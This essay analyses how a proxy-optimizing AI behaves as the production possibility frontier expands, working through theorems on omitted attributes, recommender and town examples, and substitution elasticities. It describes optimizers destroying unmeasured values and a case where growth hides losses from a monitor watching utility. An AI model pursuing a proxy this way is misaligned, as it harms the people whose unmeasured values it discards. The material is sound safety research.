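# Where a proxy optimizer lands when the production possibility frontier expands

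## The model: a goal that leaves out part of what people value

Proxy optimization is the pursuit of a measurable stand-in for something people value. Schools pursue test scores and governments pursue GDP because education and welfare are hard to measure. Economists and AI safety researchers worry that a strong enough optimizer will ruin whatever the stand-in leaves out. One version of this worry is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Several authors have recently turned the worry into theorems. Most of these theorems assume fixed resources, and it isn't obvious that they still hold when economies grow and technology changes what is possible.

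Suppose the people of a town value two attributes, factory output x and clean water y, each measured as a number that can't go below 0. True utility U, which measures how good a state is for people, is x + y. Resources and technology limit the town to states where x² + y² ≤ 100. The town starts at x = 6 and y = 8, so U = 14. It then hands its planning to an optimizer whose objective, the proxy, counts only output and omits water.

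The optimizer raises x to its maximum by putting everything into output, so it stops at x = 10 and y = 0, where U has dropped to 10. U would have been highest, at about 14.14, if the town had chosen about 7.07 of each.

On the curve x² + y² = 100, which economists call the production possibility frontier, nobody can raise one attribute without lowering the other. If technology improves and the 100 becomes 400, but the optimizer keeps its old objective, does the water still go to 0, and are people still worse off than when they started?

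### What the model assumes

The general version of the town comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people value. The feasible set contains every state that satisfies

C(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every attribute i,

where C is a cost function and bᵢ is the lower bound of attribute i. People have a true utility function U over all L attributes. They give a robot a proxy that takes only J of them as input, with J smaller than L. The robot then moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states.

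U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises, other things equal. The model therefore assumes that people always want more of every attribute, so a harm such as pollution has to be entered as its opposite, clean air. The main results also require the proxy to rise with every attribute it includes.

C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Strict increase means that every bit of clean water uses up resources that could have gone into output. It also means that no attribute helps to produce another. If factory workers fall ill without clean water, then cutting y can make x harder to achieve, and the town no longer fits the model. Continuity guarantees that any cut in clean water, however small, frees enough resources to produce some extra output.

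The lower bounds are the lowest levels the robot can physically bring about, not limits set by laws or safety rules. J is smaller than L because people cannot list or measure everything they care about, which is why they use a proxy.

The last assumption is complete optimization, meaning that the proxy's value approaches the highest level that any feasible state allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise treat the robot as a black box that may take any route. They prove from these assumptions that if the state of the world converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. They also prove that, under further conditions on U and C, low enough bounds make the outcome arbitrarily bad.

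Their own example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes (ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being), U is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that stands for users' finite attention and the space on the screen. The designers' proxy covers ad revenue and engagement quality. If it simply adds the two, the robot ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the others, so U is about 14.1. An even split, 5 of everything, would have given 20. (A square grows again below zero, so this cost function fits the assumptions only if no attribute can go negative. The same is true of the town.)

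Much of the result seems to come from the assumptions. One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that the strict-increase assumptions were "doing a lot of work" and that a hasty reader might think more was going on. The model also covers only one way for a proxy to go wrong, which is to leave attributes out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth points out that a proxy can also count every attribute but get the weights wrong, or track something people don't value because it correlates with something they do. Neth still thinks proxies that leave attributes out are worth studying, since limits on measurement produce them all the time.

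### Older versions of the idea

Economists studied a similar model three decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered workers who divide their attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the tested skills.

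Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a contractor and can measure timely completion but not courtesy or attention to detail. How hard the contractor finds the work depends only on the total attention it takes, so moving an hour from one task to the other makes the job no harder. Any bonus for timely completion, however small, therefore leads the contractor to give the unmeasured task no attention. They conclude that the homeowner does best with a fixed wage and no bonus.

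In Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor model, the worker's total effort can vary, although summaries sometimes describe it as fixed. A larger bonus draws out more effort, but the unmeasured task still gets none. This is an early hint about the effect of growth, but a limited one, because Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the unmeasured task gets no attention, however punctual the contractor is.

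The best-known statement of this idea in AI is informal. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. An Alignment Forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, agrees that this is likely true when the optimizer pushes the variables in its objective to unusual values, but finds it less clear when those variables need only reach plausible values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replace "often" with "always" by assuming that the proxy increases without limit in every variable it mentions, so that reaching a plausible value is never enough.

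### Four kinds of growth

We can add growth to the model by writing the constraint as C(s) ≤ g, where g is the budget and sets how far out the frontier lies. The budget is 100 in both the town example and the content example, though in the latter Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell include the 100 in C itself. In the simplest sense, growth is an increase in g.

For any single value of g, this is still the original model, because subtracting g from C gives back the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. The theorems therefore hold on each frontier separately, but they don't compare one frontier with the next. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, made this restriction explicit in its summary of the paper, which says that people raise attributes by spending "a fixed, finite resource".

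A larger g is only one of the things that people mean by growth, and the others change different parts of the model.

- All goods become cheaper. This is the rise in g, with C unchanged. When g goes from 100 to 400 in the town, the most it can have of either attribute doubles, and every mix it could afford before becomes affordable at twice the size.
- One good becomes cheaper. Here C itself changes. Better machines might turn the town's constraint into x²/4 + y² ≤ 100, which allows an output of 20 but still no more than 10 of clean water.
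- Worse states become reachable. A lower bound falls. A new pump, for instance, can drain an aquifer that the old pumps could not reach. Few people would call this growth, yet the technology that raises output is often what does it.
- New attributes appear. L rises, because people come to value something that did not exist before. Whoever wrote the proxy could not have included it, so it starts out omitted.

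A real technology will usually do several of these at once, but it helps to take them one at a time because the four may not all move the outcome in the same direction.

Very little published work puts growth into this model directly, and nobody seems to have argued in print that growth undercuts it. The closest treatment, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), suggests that it does not. The paper describes a hypothetical economy run by an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. Output goes to two consumption goods and to investment, which makes the economy grow. People need both goods, but the AI's objective counts only one. The other uses resources without adding to the objective, so the AI sets it to its minimum, typically zero, however fast the economy is growing.

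They also consider a case in which separating the two goods requires a technology that does not exist yet. The omitted good is then safe until someone or something discovers how to produce the other good without it, and this growth makes a worse state reachable.

Growiec and Prettner's result has limited implications for human welfare because they choose as the omitted good something people cannot live without, such as fresh water or oxygen. This choice assumes that more of the other good cannot compensate. If the omitted good is something like free time, more of the other good may or may not compensate.

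*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developing advanced AI inside a growth-based economic system makes the risks larger, and proposes replacing optimizing with satisficing, which means aiming for enough instead of the most. This is an argument against growth as a goal, and it doesn't support the idea that growth rescues a bad proxy. Another NeurIPS reviewer noticed that one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, in which the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, makes sense only in a static world. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting it back. This objection doesn't affect the main theorems.

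### Growth and harder optimization

More capable technology brings both growth and better optimizers, and the two are easy to confuse. Growth changes the set of feasible states, while a better optimizer brings the world closer to the state that scores best on the proxy without changing that set.

In the town, with g held at 100, harder optimization moves the world along the curve. Starting from x = 6 and y = 8, U rises from 14 to 14.14 at the best point, where x and y are both about 7.07. U is back to 14 at x = 8 and y = 6. At x = 9, y is about 4.36 and U is about 13.36, and at the end of the curve U is 10. People gain a little and then lose a lot, even though the town's resources never change. Growth moves the curve itself. With g at 400, the town could have x = 12 and y = 16, twice its starting amounts, but this alone does not determine where an optimizer will take it.

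*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives optimization power its own parameter, k. The model has a fixed set of states, each with a starting probability. An optimizer with power k shifts probability towards states that score well on its objective, and the shift gets more extreme as k rises. One version, called the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

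They also describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A faulty objective gives the first three the same scores but gives the crash a 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the Boltzmann formula gives a 25% chance of a crash and an average human rating of 0.5 at k = 0. With the same four settings, raising k to 10 increases the chance of a crash to about 70% and lowers the average rating to about 0.26. At k = 100, a crash is almost certain.

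A weak optimizer with a bad objective may do little harm, and may even do some good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows formally that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing the proxy causes a catastrophe unless people can convey an astronomical amount of information about what they value. It also shows that, however little they convey, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on the present level of performance. These results concern the agent's capability, not whether an expanding frontier helps.

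In practice, frontier growth and stronger optimization will tend to arrive together, since an AI that invents ways to make things with fewer resources is probably also good at finding extreme plans. To isolate the effect of growth, one has to compare complete optimization on a small frontier with complete optimization on a large one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption of complete optimization is useful for this comparison, even if no real system meets it.

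### Three questions about the outcome

"Does growth help?" can mean at least three things: where the omitted attribute ends up, whether people are better off than in the status quo (the state of the world before anyone optimized the proxy), or how far they are from the best state they could have had. In the town with g = 100, the water ends at 0, and people are 4 units of U worse off than in the status quo and about 4.14 units short of the best state.

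Neth calls the last two amounts actual proxy loss and ideal proxy loss. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the status quo minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the same difference with the best feasible state in place of the status quo. Neth's example again has two attributes with U = x + y and a proxy that counts only x, but the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and the lower bounds are 0. The optimizer ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started at 3 of each, U falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it started at 2 of each, U rises from 4 to about 4.25, so people are slightly better off even though they have lost all of y. The best feasible state has a U of about 6.64, so the ideal proxy loss is about 2.4 in both cases.

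Growth widens the gap between these measures because the status quo is set by the past, while the best feasible state improves as the frontier expands. When the town's budget goes from 100 to 400, the status quo is still worth 14, but the best attainable U rises from about 14.14 to about 28.28. An outcome can therefore beat the status quo by a growing margin while falling further short of what was possible.

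One might also object that 14 is too low a baseline. If the town had kept its old mix of output and water as it grew, it would have reached x = 12 and y = 16, for a U of 28, and people may well feel that the optimizer deprived them of that outcome. With a fixed budget, this comparison is the same as the comparison with the status quo, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did not need to separate them.

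## Growth with an unchanged lower bound: the same corner on a larger frontier

The simplest kind of growth makes everything cheaper at once and leaves the lower bounds unchanged. In the town, the budget rises from 100 to 400 while the lower bound on clean water stays at 0. The first theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper implies that none of the new money goes to clean water, even though the town could now afford more of everything.

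### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that is continuous, rises with every attribute it includes and omits at least one attribute. If the optimizer brings the world to a final state s*, then every omitted attribute k is at its lower bound, s*ₖ = bₖ. Economists call an optimum with at least one attribute at its lower bound a corner solution.

Neth gives the short original proof in full. Let g be the budget. The proof first assumes, for contradiction, that the final state leaves some omitted attribute k above its lower bound.

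1. Lower k by a small amount ε, without going below bₖ. C is strictly increasing, so the cost falls and is now strictly less than g.
2. C is also continuous, so some mentioned attribute j can rise by a small amount δ without taking the cost above g. The new state is feasible.
3. The proxy ignores k and rises with j, so the new state scores higher than s*.
4. Under complete optimization, no feasible state scores higher than s*. This is a contradiction, so k must have been at its lower bound after all.

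Suppose the optimizer in the town had stopped at y = 1 and x ≈ 9.95. Halving the water to y = 0.5 would free 0.75 of the budget, enough to raise output to about 9.99. The same argument applies at y = 0.5 and at every other level above 0.

This proof uses the budget only as an upper limit on cost, so the result holds on every larger frontier, provided the optimization still converges. The omitted attributes are at the same lower bounds before and after growth, so the mentioned attributes receive all the gains.

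Growth reduces the output the town must give up to protect the omitted attribute. Keeping one unit of clean water lowers output by about 0.05 units when g is 100, about 0.025 when g is 400, and about 0.0005 when g is a million. A person running the town would surely accept that last loss. The optimizer won't, because its proxy gives water no value, so any gain in output, however small, outweighs the water.

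U doesn't appear in the proof of Theorem 1. Neth points out that the theorem requires only the proxy, not U, to be strictly increasing. This makes the theorem more general, but it also means the theorem doesn't establish whether people are better or worse off at the corner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal".

### The content recommender with a growing budget

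Their content recommender shows how much the outcome can depend on the budget. Its proxy adds up ad revenue and engagement quality and leaves out content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attribute levels can't add up to more than g, and all four lower bounds are 0, as the squared cost requires. If diversity could fall to −5, the optimizer would still stop at 0, because a level of −5 uses as much of the budget as a level of 5.

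The optimizer splits the whole budget evenly between the two mentioned attributes. Each reaches √(g/2), so U at the corner is √(2g). In the best state for people, all four attributes get an equal share of the budget. Each reaches √g/2, so U is 2√g. Suppose the status quo is 5 of each attribute, so U is 20.

| Budget g | Each mentioned attribute | Each omitted attribute | U at the corner | Best possible U | Corner minus status quo |
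|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 20 | −5.86 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 28.28 | 0 |
| 400 | 14.14 | 0 | 28.28 | 40 | +8.28 |

Diversity and well-being gain nothing from growth, yet people break even at a budget g of 200 and are better off than before at 400. This is possible because the optimizer can lower diversity and well-being by at most 5 units each while their lower bounds stay unchanged, whereas ad revenue and engagement can grow indefinitely. The result depends on U being a sum, so that more ad revenue can make up for lost well-being. People still fall further short of the best possible state as the budget grows. The corner is always about 29% below the best U, so the shortfall doubles from 5.86 to 11.72 as g goes from 100 to 400.

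The break-even budget depends on the starting point. Five units of each attribute is the best state that a budget of 100 allows, so starting there gives the highest break-even budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine the recommender starting with a chronological or random ranking, which gives users plenty of diversity and well-being. If that ranking provides 1 unit of each mentioned attribute and 7 of each omitted one, U starts at 16, and the corner reaches the same U at a budget of 128.

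The growth needed to break even also depends on how much the proxy leaves out. If people value L attributes in this way, start with an even split, and give the optimizer a proxy that counts J of them equally, the budget has to grow by a factor of L/J before they break even. That factor is 2 in the example, and it would be 50 with 100 attributes and a proxy that counts two.

Reaching break-even can take a long time. Doubling the budget increases the affordable amounts by about 41%, because costs rise with the square of the amount. If the affordable amounts grow by 2% a year, that increase takes between 17 and 18 years. An optimizer that reaches the corner quickly leaves people worse off than in the status quo for nearly all of that time.

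Neth proposes two conditions that make proxy optimization harmful, and growth affects them differently. The stronger one, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its lower bound in the status quo, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the status quo. With a budget of 100, the recommender satisfies this condition. Its best state with no diversity has about 5.77 of each of the other three attributes, for a U of 17.3. As the budget grows, more states become feasible. At about 133, a state with no diversity can match the status quo, so the condition fails.

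The weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible state keep some omitted attribute above its lower bound. The recommender satisfies it at every budget, since its best state is always an even split. So in this example, the argument that the proxy makes people worse off than they were fails once the budget grows enough, but the argument that they could have done better still holds.

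### When growth must raise U at the corner

In the table, U at the corner rises with every increase in the budget. We can prove that this must happen in two cases.

The first case is a proxy that mentions a single attribute. At the corner, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound, and the mentioned attribute is as high as the budget allows. When g increases, the old corner no longer uses the whole budget, so by continuity the mentioned attribute can rise, and the optimizer raises it. The omitted attributes stay at their lower bounds, so U rises, because it increases with every attribute.

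The second case allows several mentioned attributes but requires the proxy to rank states as U does when every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. The optimizer's choice is then also the best for people among the affordable states of this kind. A larger budget keeps all of those states affordable and leaves some resources unspent at the old corner. Spending them on any mentioned attribute raises U, and the new corner must be at least as good as the resulting state. The recommender belongs to this case because U equals the proxy when diversity and well-being are at 0.

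The proxy has to rank outcomes as U does when the omitted attributes are at their lower bounds, which may be far from their initial levels. For some of their other results, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build a proxy by taking U and fixing the omitted attributes at their initial levels. If U is a sum, the levels at which they are fixed don't affect the ranking. But if people tolerate advertising only while their community is thriving, a proxy built while the community is thriving may rank ad revenue too highly once well-being has fallen to 0.

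U can still rise when the proxy's ranking doesn't match people's. Suppose the recommender's proxy counts engagement three times as heavily as ad revenue, while people value them equally. The optimizer then chooses three times as much engagement as ad revenue, and U at the corner rises from about 12.65 at a budget of 100 to 25.30 at 400. Both values are lower than with equal proxy weights, but U still doubles.

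However, the guarantee no longer holds, because an optimizer with a different ranking may change its mix as well as its scale when the frontier expands. It may give up some of a mentioned attribute that people value highly to get more of one they value less, so growth can lower U even though no lower bound has moved.

Cross and colleagues study proxies that include every attribute but trade them off differently from people. They prove that if the feasible set is bounded, any point on the frontier is the sole optimum of some strictly increasing proxy. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and is trained to care about both meals served and customer satisfaction. For some proxy that rises with both, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

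In the recommender, the optimizer may split the budget g evenly between the two mentioned attributes, put it all into one, or land anywhere in between, depending on the proxy. U at the corner therefore lies between √g and √(2g). With a budget of 100, U is between 10 and 14.14. With a budget of 400, it is at least 20, so any strictly increasing proxy that mentions two attributes at least breaks even with the status quo. So in this example, a bad ranking can only delay the benefits of growth.

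### Why a higher maximum says nothing about U

Enlarging the feasible set can't lower the maximum of the objective being optimized, because every old state is still available. Here that objective is the proxy, so this doesn't guarantee that growth won't lower U. The result extended to U in the second case above only because the proxy and U gave the same ranking.

Suppose the railway junction from Cross and colleagues at first has only one of its two switches. The AI can let both trains go straight, which people rate 0.9, or turn one of them, which they rate 0.4. The faulty objective scores both settings as people do, so the AI sends the trains straight. Then engineers install the second switch, which adds two settings, including the crash. The highest available score on the faulty objective rises from 0.9 to 1, and the AI chooses the crash to get it. The human rating of the outcome falls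 from 0.9 to 0, although the highest human rating available is still 0.9.

### What would move the optimizer off the corner

The corner result depends on several assumptions, and an optimizer may stop short of the corner if any of these fails:

- Cutting the omitted attribute frees resources. If clean water costs nothing to keep, the optimizer gains nothing by removing it, and if factories need clean water, removing it may cost output.
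- The proxy never stops rising. An optimizer that wants only a certain amount of output has no use for further resources once it reaches that amount.
- No rule protects the omitted attribute. If the optimizer has to keep water at 3 or above, step 1 of the proof works only down to 3.
- Resources can move in arbitrarily small amounts. If the town can produce output only in whole units, a budget of 110 allows 10 units and leaves 10 of the budget unused, so the optimizer loses nothing by leaving up to 3.16 of clean water. At a budget of 121, however, an eleventh unit becomes affordable and the water has to go to 0.

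The optimization also has to be complete. Suppose the town's optimizer stops as soon as output is within 0.01 of its maximum. It could stop with up to 0.45 units of clean water left at a budget of 100, and up to 4.47 at a budget of a million, because keeping the same amount of water reduces output by much less at the larger budget. This tolerance allows more water to survive but doesn't ensure that any will, since the optimizer could also stop with none left.

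Growth can break the assumption that the optimization converges. With squared costs, unlimited output would need an unlimited budget. Suppose instead that the town's cost function is x/(1 + x) + y/(1 + y), so that each extra unit of output costs less than the last and the total cost of output never reaches 1. At a budget of 0.9, the optimizer lands at the usual corner, x = 9 and y = 0. At a budget of 1.5, the town can keep y = 1, which costs 0.5, and raise output without limit. The proxy then has no maximum, so Theorem 1 no longer applies, and the optimizer doesn't need the resources that the water uses.

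The robot might destroy the water even if it gains nothing by doing so. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, needs a separate assumption to rule out a robot that lowers omitted attributes for no purpose. I would not rely on this exception in practice, because it requires a bounded total cost. Copies of software may come close to that, but anything that uses land or energy does not.

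Finally, the proxy has to stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can reach the best state if they keep rewriting the proxy and the robot holds everything the proxy doesn't mention constant. Each new proxy must mention the attributes where a little more of the budget would add the most and the least to U. Neth objects that this method requires people to measure every attribute, which they can't do.

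Neth suggests the less demanding strategy of monitoring U and stopping the optimizer when U falls. But growth can offset the loss that would otherwise make U fall. Suppose the recommender's budget doubles from 100 to 200 while the optimizer moves steadily from 5 of every attribute to 10 of each mentioned attribute and none of the others. Halfway there, the recommender has 7.5 of each mentioned attribute and 2.5 of each omitted one, at a cost of 125. U stays at 20 throughout, so people who wait for it to fall will never stop the optimizer, even as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

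## Whether more of the measured good can make up for the loss

Growth made up for the loss in the recommender example because U was a sum, but many things people value don't trade off one for one. A town that has lost its clean water may benefit from a second factory, but probably not enough to make up for the loss, and a third will help less.

In a simpler example, a town divides a budget g between output x and clean water y, so that x + y ≤ g. It starts with 5 of each, and water cannot fall below 1. The proxy measures only output, so the optimizer cuts water to 1 and spends the rest of the budget on output, ending at the corner x = g − 1 and y = 1.

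Suppose U is one of three averages of x and y: the arithmetic mean (x + y)/2, the geometric mean √(xy), or the harmonic mean 2xy/(x + y). All three equal 5 in the status quo and g/2 when the budget is split evenly, but they differ at the corner.

| Budget g | Arithmetic mean at the corner | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 26 | 13 | 5 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.95 | 1.98 |
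| 1,000 | 500 | 31.6 | 2.00 |

With the arithmetic mean, people lose nothing even before the economy grows, because each unit of water they give up yields a unit of output. With the geometric mean, U falls by 2 at first and returns to 5 when the budget reaches 26. With the harmonic mean, people never recover, because U at the corner is 2 − 2/g, which stays below 2 however large the budget gets. The optimizer does the same thing in all three columns, so the difference comes entirely from what people value.

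### The elasticity of substitution

The three means belong to one family, which economists call the constant-elasticity utility function:

U = ((x^ρ + y^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily more of one attribute makes up for less of the other in people's valuation. If people were buying both attributes and water became 1% more expensive relative to output, they would cut their ratio of water to output by about σ%. The arithmetic mean has an infinite σ, the geometric mean has σ = 1 (as a limit, since the formula breaks down at exactly 1), and the harmonic mean has σ = 1/2. Attributes with σ above 1 are substitutes, and attributes with σ below 1 are complements. These terms describe only people's preferences, not whether the factories need water to operate.

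We can find the general rule by substituting the corner into the formula and letting g rise. At the corner, water is at its lower bound b and output is g − b.

- If σ is above 1, ρ is positive. The output term grows without limit, so U does too, and people eventually recover from any loss.
- If σ equals 1, U is √(b(g − b)). This also grows without limit, provided b is above 0.
- If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. The output term now shrinks towards 0 as output rises, and U approaches a ceiling of b × 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

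For the harmonic mean the ceiling is 2b, which is the 2 in the table. The town can still recover if the ceiling is above the status quo. With a lower bound of 1 and a status quo worth 5, enough growth makes up for the lost water if σ is above about 0.70, but not otherwise. At σ = 0.8, for example, the ceiling is 16, and the town is back at 5 when the budget reaches about 78.

Whether people recover also depends on how much weight water gets. The formula above gives it half. With a harmonic mean that gives water only 15%, the ceiling rises from 2 to about 6.7, and people recover at a budget of 18. So the loss is permanent only if the omitted attribute is both hard to replace and fairly important.

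Recovery is much harder when the lower bound is zero. If the optimizer can remove the water completely, U at the corner is 0 for every σ of 1 or less, whatever the budget. The geometric mean, which recovered at a budget of 26 when the lower bound was 1, now never recovers. This change is gradual, because the budget needed for recovery is 25/b + b, where b is the lower bound. It is about 250 when b is 0.1 and about 2,500 when b is 0.01. With σ above 1, people can still recover from a complete loss, but they need a larger budget. At σ = 1.7, the town breaks even at a budget of about 27 with no water, compared with about 14 when one unit remains.

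In Growiec and Prettner's AI-run economy and Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor model, nothing makes up for a complete loss of the omitted attribute, just as when σ is 1 or less.

The level that people can't do without can be above zero. Drupp's *Limits to Substitution between Ecosystem Services and Manufactured Goods* uses a model in which people need a minimum amount of what nature provides. If the town needs 1 unit of water to subsist, the geometric mean becomes √(x(y − 1)), and a lower bound of 1 does as much damage as a lower bound of 0 did before.

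### When people have enough of the measured good

Even when the goods are perfect substitutes, growth can fail to make up for the loss because people have had enough of what it supplies (satiation). Suppose U is the arithmetic mean again, but output beyond 8 units is of no use to anyone. At the corner, people then have 8 useful units of output and 1 of water, so U is 4.5 whether the budget is 9 or 9 million. That is below the status quo of 5. Growth could bring a gain only if people wanted more than 9 units of output.

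The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries on health, education and income, combines satiation with limited substitution. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) explains that the index switched to a geometric mean in 2010, partly so that a high score in one dimension would not fully compensate for a low score in another. Income enters as a logarithm, so an extra $100 counts for much more at $500 a head than at $5,000, and income above $75,000 a head doesn't count.

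The index is itself a proxy, but its formula is a useful example of what people might value. Suppose a country scores 0.7 out of 1 on all three dimensions, and an optimizer pursues income alone. The income score reaches its maximum of 1 when income hits the cap. If health and education fall equally, the overall index is lower than before once both drop below about 0.59, and further income growth can't make up for the loss. The index uses a geometric mean, but with an arithmetic mean the threshold would still be 0.55, so in this range the cap is the main reason income can't compensate. The choice of mean matters more when a score is close to 0. If education falls to 0, the geometric mean is 0, while the arithmetic mean could still be as high as 0.67.

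Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends some complementarity between the three dimensions, arguing that balanced development matters to both individuals and societies. *Better Futures*, a set of essays by the research organisation Forethought on how good the long-run future could be, applies a similar idea on a larger scale. In one model, the value of the future is the product of many factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Six factors that average 0.78 can have a product of only 0.021 if one of them is 0.03.

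In Forethought's model, the good factors can't make up for a bad one, however rich the future is, because the model multiplies the factors together and none can exceed 1. The product alone doesn't imply this, since the geometric mean is also based on a product, and growth repaired the loss there because output had no maximum.

### What people's choices suggest

A lot depends on σ. Environmental economists have argued about it for decades, because it bears on whether produced goods can replace natural ones. Supporters of weak sustainability hold that a society can run down its forests and fisheries if it builds up enough machines, buildings and knowledge. Supporters of strong sustainability think produced goods can't replace much of what nature provides.

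*Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest estimate. It draws on 396 studies that asked people how much they would pay for environmental benefits such as cleaner air or a protected forest, and compares average willingness to pay with average income across 735 samples. Where average income was 10% higher, people were willing to pay roughly 6% more. If nature were very hard to replace, willingness to pay would rise faster than income. In the constant-elasticity function, σ is 1 divided by the income elasticity of willingness to pay. The estimated elasticity of 0.59 therefore gives a σ of 1.70 (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.22), which makes nature and market goods substitutes, though far from perfect ones.

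*Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2024) measured σ more directly and got a very different answer. More than 2,000 Germans repeatedly divided a budget between income and donations that pay for planting forest trees, at varying relative prices. How a person's split changes with the relative price reveals that person's σ. Among the roughly 1,500 people whose choices were consistent enough to analyse, the median σ was about 0.4, and the middle half ranged from about 0.1 to 1. Most of these people treated trees and income as complements. The results were similar whether or not the choices involved real money.

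The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the dividing line. At σ = 1.70, the town recovers once its budget reaches about 14 (13 to 16 across the confidence interval). At σ = 0.4, U at the corner never rises above about 1.6, so people stay worse off however large the budget grows.

Neither estimate is a safe guide to the corner. The German experiment covers one country and one environmental good, and people may split a donation budget evenly out of fairness, which has little to do with how replaceable forests are. The meta-analysis covers 74 countries, but it infers σ indirectly and depends on the constant-elasticity function being right. Drupp and colleagues note an argument that surveys of this type understate the effect of income on willingness to pay. If so, the true σ is lower than 1.70. Where a study asked about several sizes of environmental change, they used the smallest, since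 it is closest to what respondents know. That is sensible for pricing small policies, but a move to the optimizer's corner is about the largest change possible.

There are also signs that σ isn't constant. In Drupp's model with a subsistence requirement, the average elasticity starts at about 2 and declines over time. The meta-analysis gives an income elasticity of 1.91 for the quarter of samples with the highest incomes, which would put σ at about 0.52, but the margin of error is wide and a simple split at the median income shows almost no difference. If substitution gets harder as people get richer or nature gets scarcer, then growth and the optimizer both lower σ, and an estimate made today overstates how well the measured good can make up for the loss at the corner.

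Even without a corner, σ determines whether the actual course of growth is good for people. Drupp and colleagues estimate that between 1993 and 2016 global GDP per head rose by 1.82% a year, while a combined measure of ecosystem services fell by 1.01% a year. Suppose that people start with 5 units of each and value them equally, and that both trends continue. At σ = 1.70, U rises indefinitely. At σ = 0.4, it peaks after about 14 years and falls below its starting level before year 30.

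When people disagree about σ, using one σ for the whole population tends to understate what the omitted attribute is worth to them. At the town's original corner, with 9 units of output and 1 of water, someone with σ = 1.70 would trade output for a little more water at a rate of about 3.6 to 1, while someone with σ = 0.4 would trade at 243 to 1. The average of the two rates is about 123, but a person whose 1/σ is halfway between theirs would accept only about 30. Drupp and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given average of 1/σ, more disagreement raises the average value people put on the environmental good, unless they have equal amounts of both goods.

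### How low the lower bound has to be

All of these examples take the lower bound as given. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider what happens when it can be arbitrarily low, and their second theorem gives conditions under which the corner must be harmful.

The condition is compactness. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are affordable and give people at least u, ignoring lower bounds, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, if you go far enough in any direction, the state becomes either unaffordable or worse than u.

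Compactness is equivalent to the following condition (Theorem 2). For every utility level u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute k, there is a level B such that the optimizer leaves people with utility u or less whenever the lower bound of k is below B. So under compactness, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

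The proof that compactness leads to harm is short.

1. Consider all the affordable states worth at least u to people. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. (If no state is worth u, there is nothing to prove.)
2. Starting from that state, lower attribute k slightly and spend the savings on a mentioned attribute. If the lower bound of k is low enough to permit this, the new state is feasible and scores higher on the proxy.
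3. The optimizer approaches the highest feasible score, so it must eventually pass the best score from step 1. Every state beyond that point is worth less than u.

The arithmetic mean fails the condition. A state with 1,000,010 units of output and −1,000,000 of water costs 10 and is worth 5, so the set of affordable states worth at least 5 is unbounded. The geometric and harmonic means don't fit the theorem either. They make no sense for negative amounts, and U can't fall below 0 when all amounts are non-negative.

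A different utility function shows how growth affects the theorem. Let an attribute at level s be worth ln(1 + s) when s is 0 or more, and s when s is negative. Above zero, each further unit adds less value than the one before, while each unit lost below zero lowers the value by 1. U is the sum of these values for x and y, and the budget constraint is still x + y ≤ g. At the status quo, x and y are both 5 and U is about 3.58.

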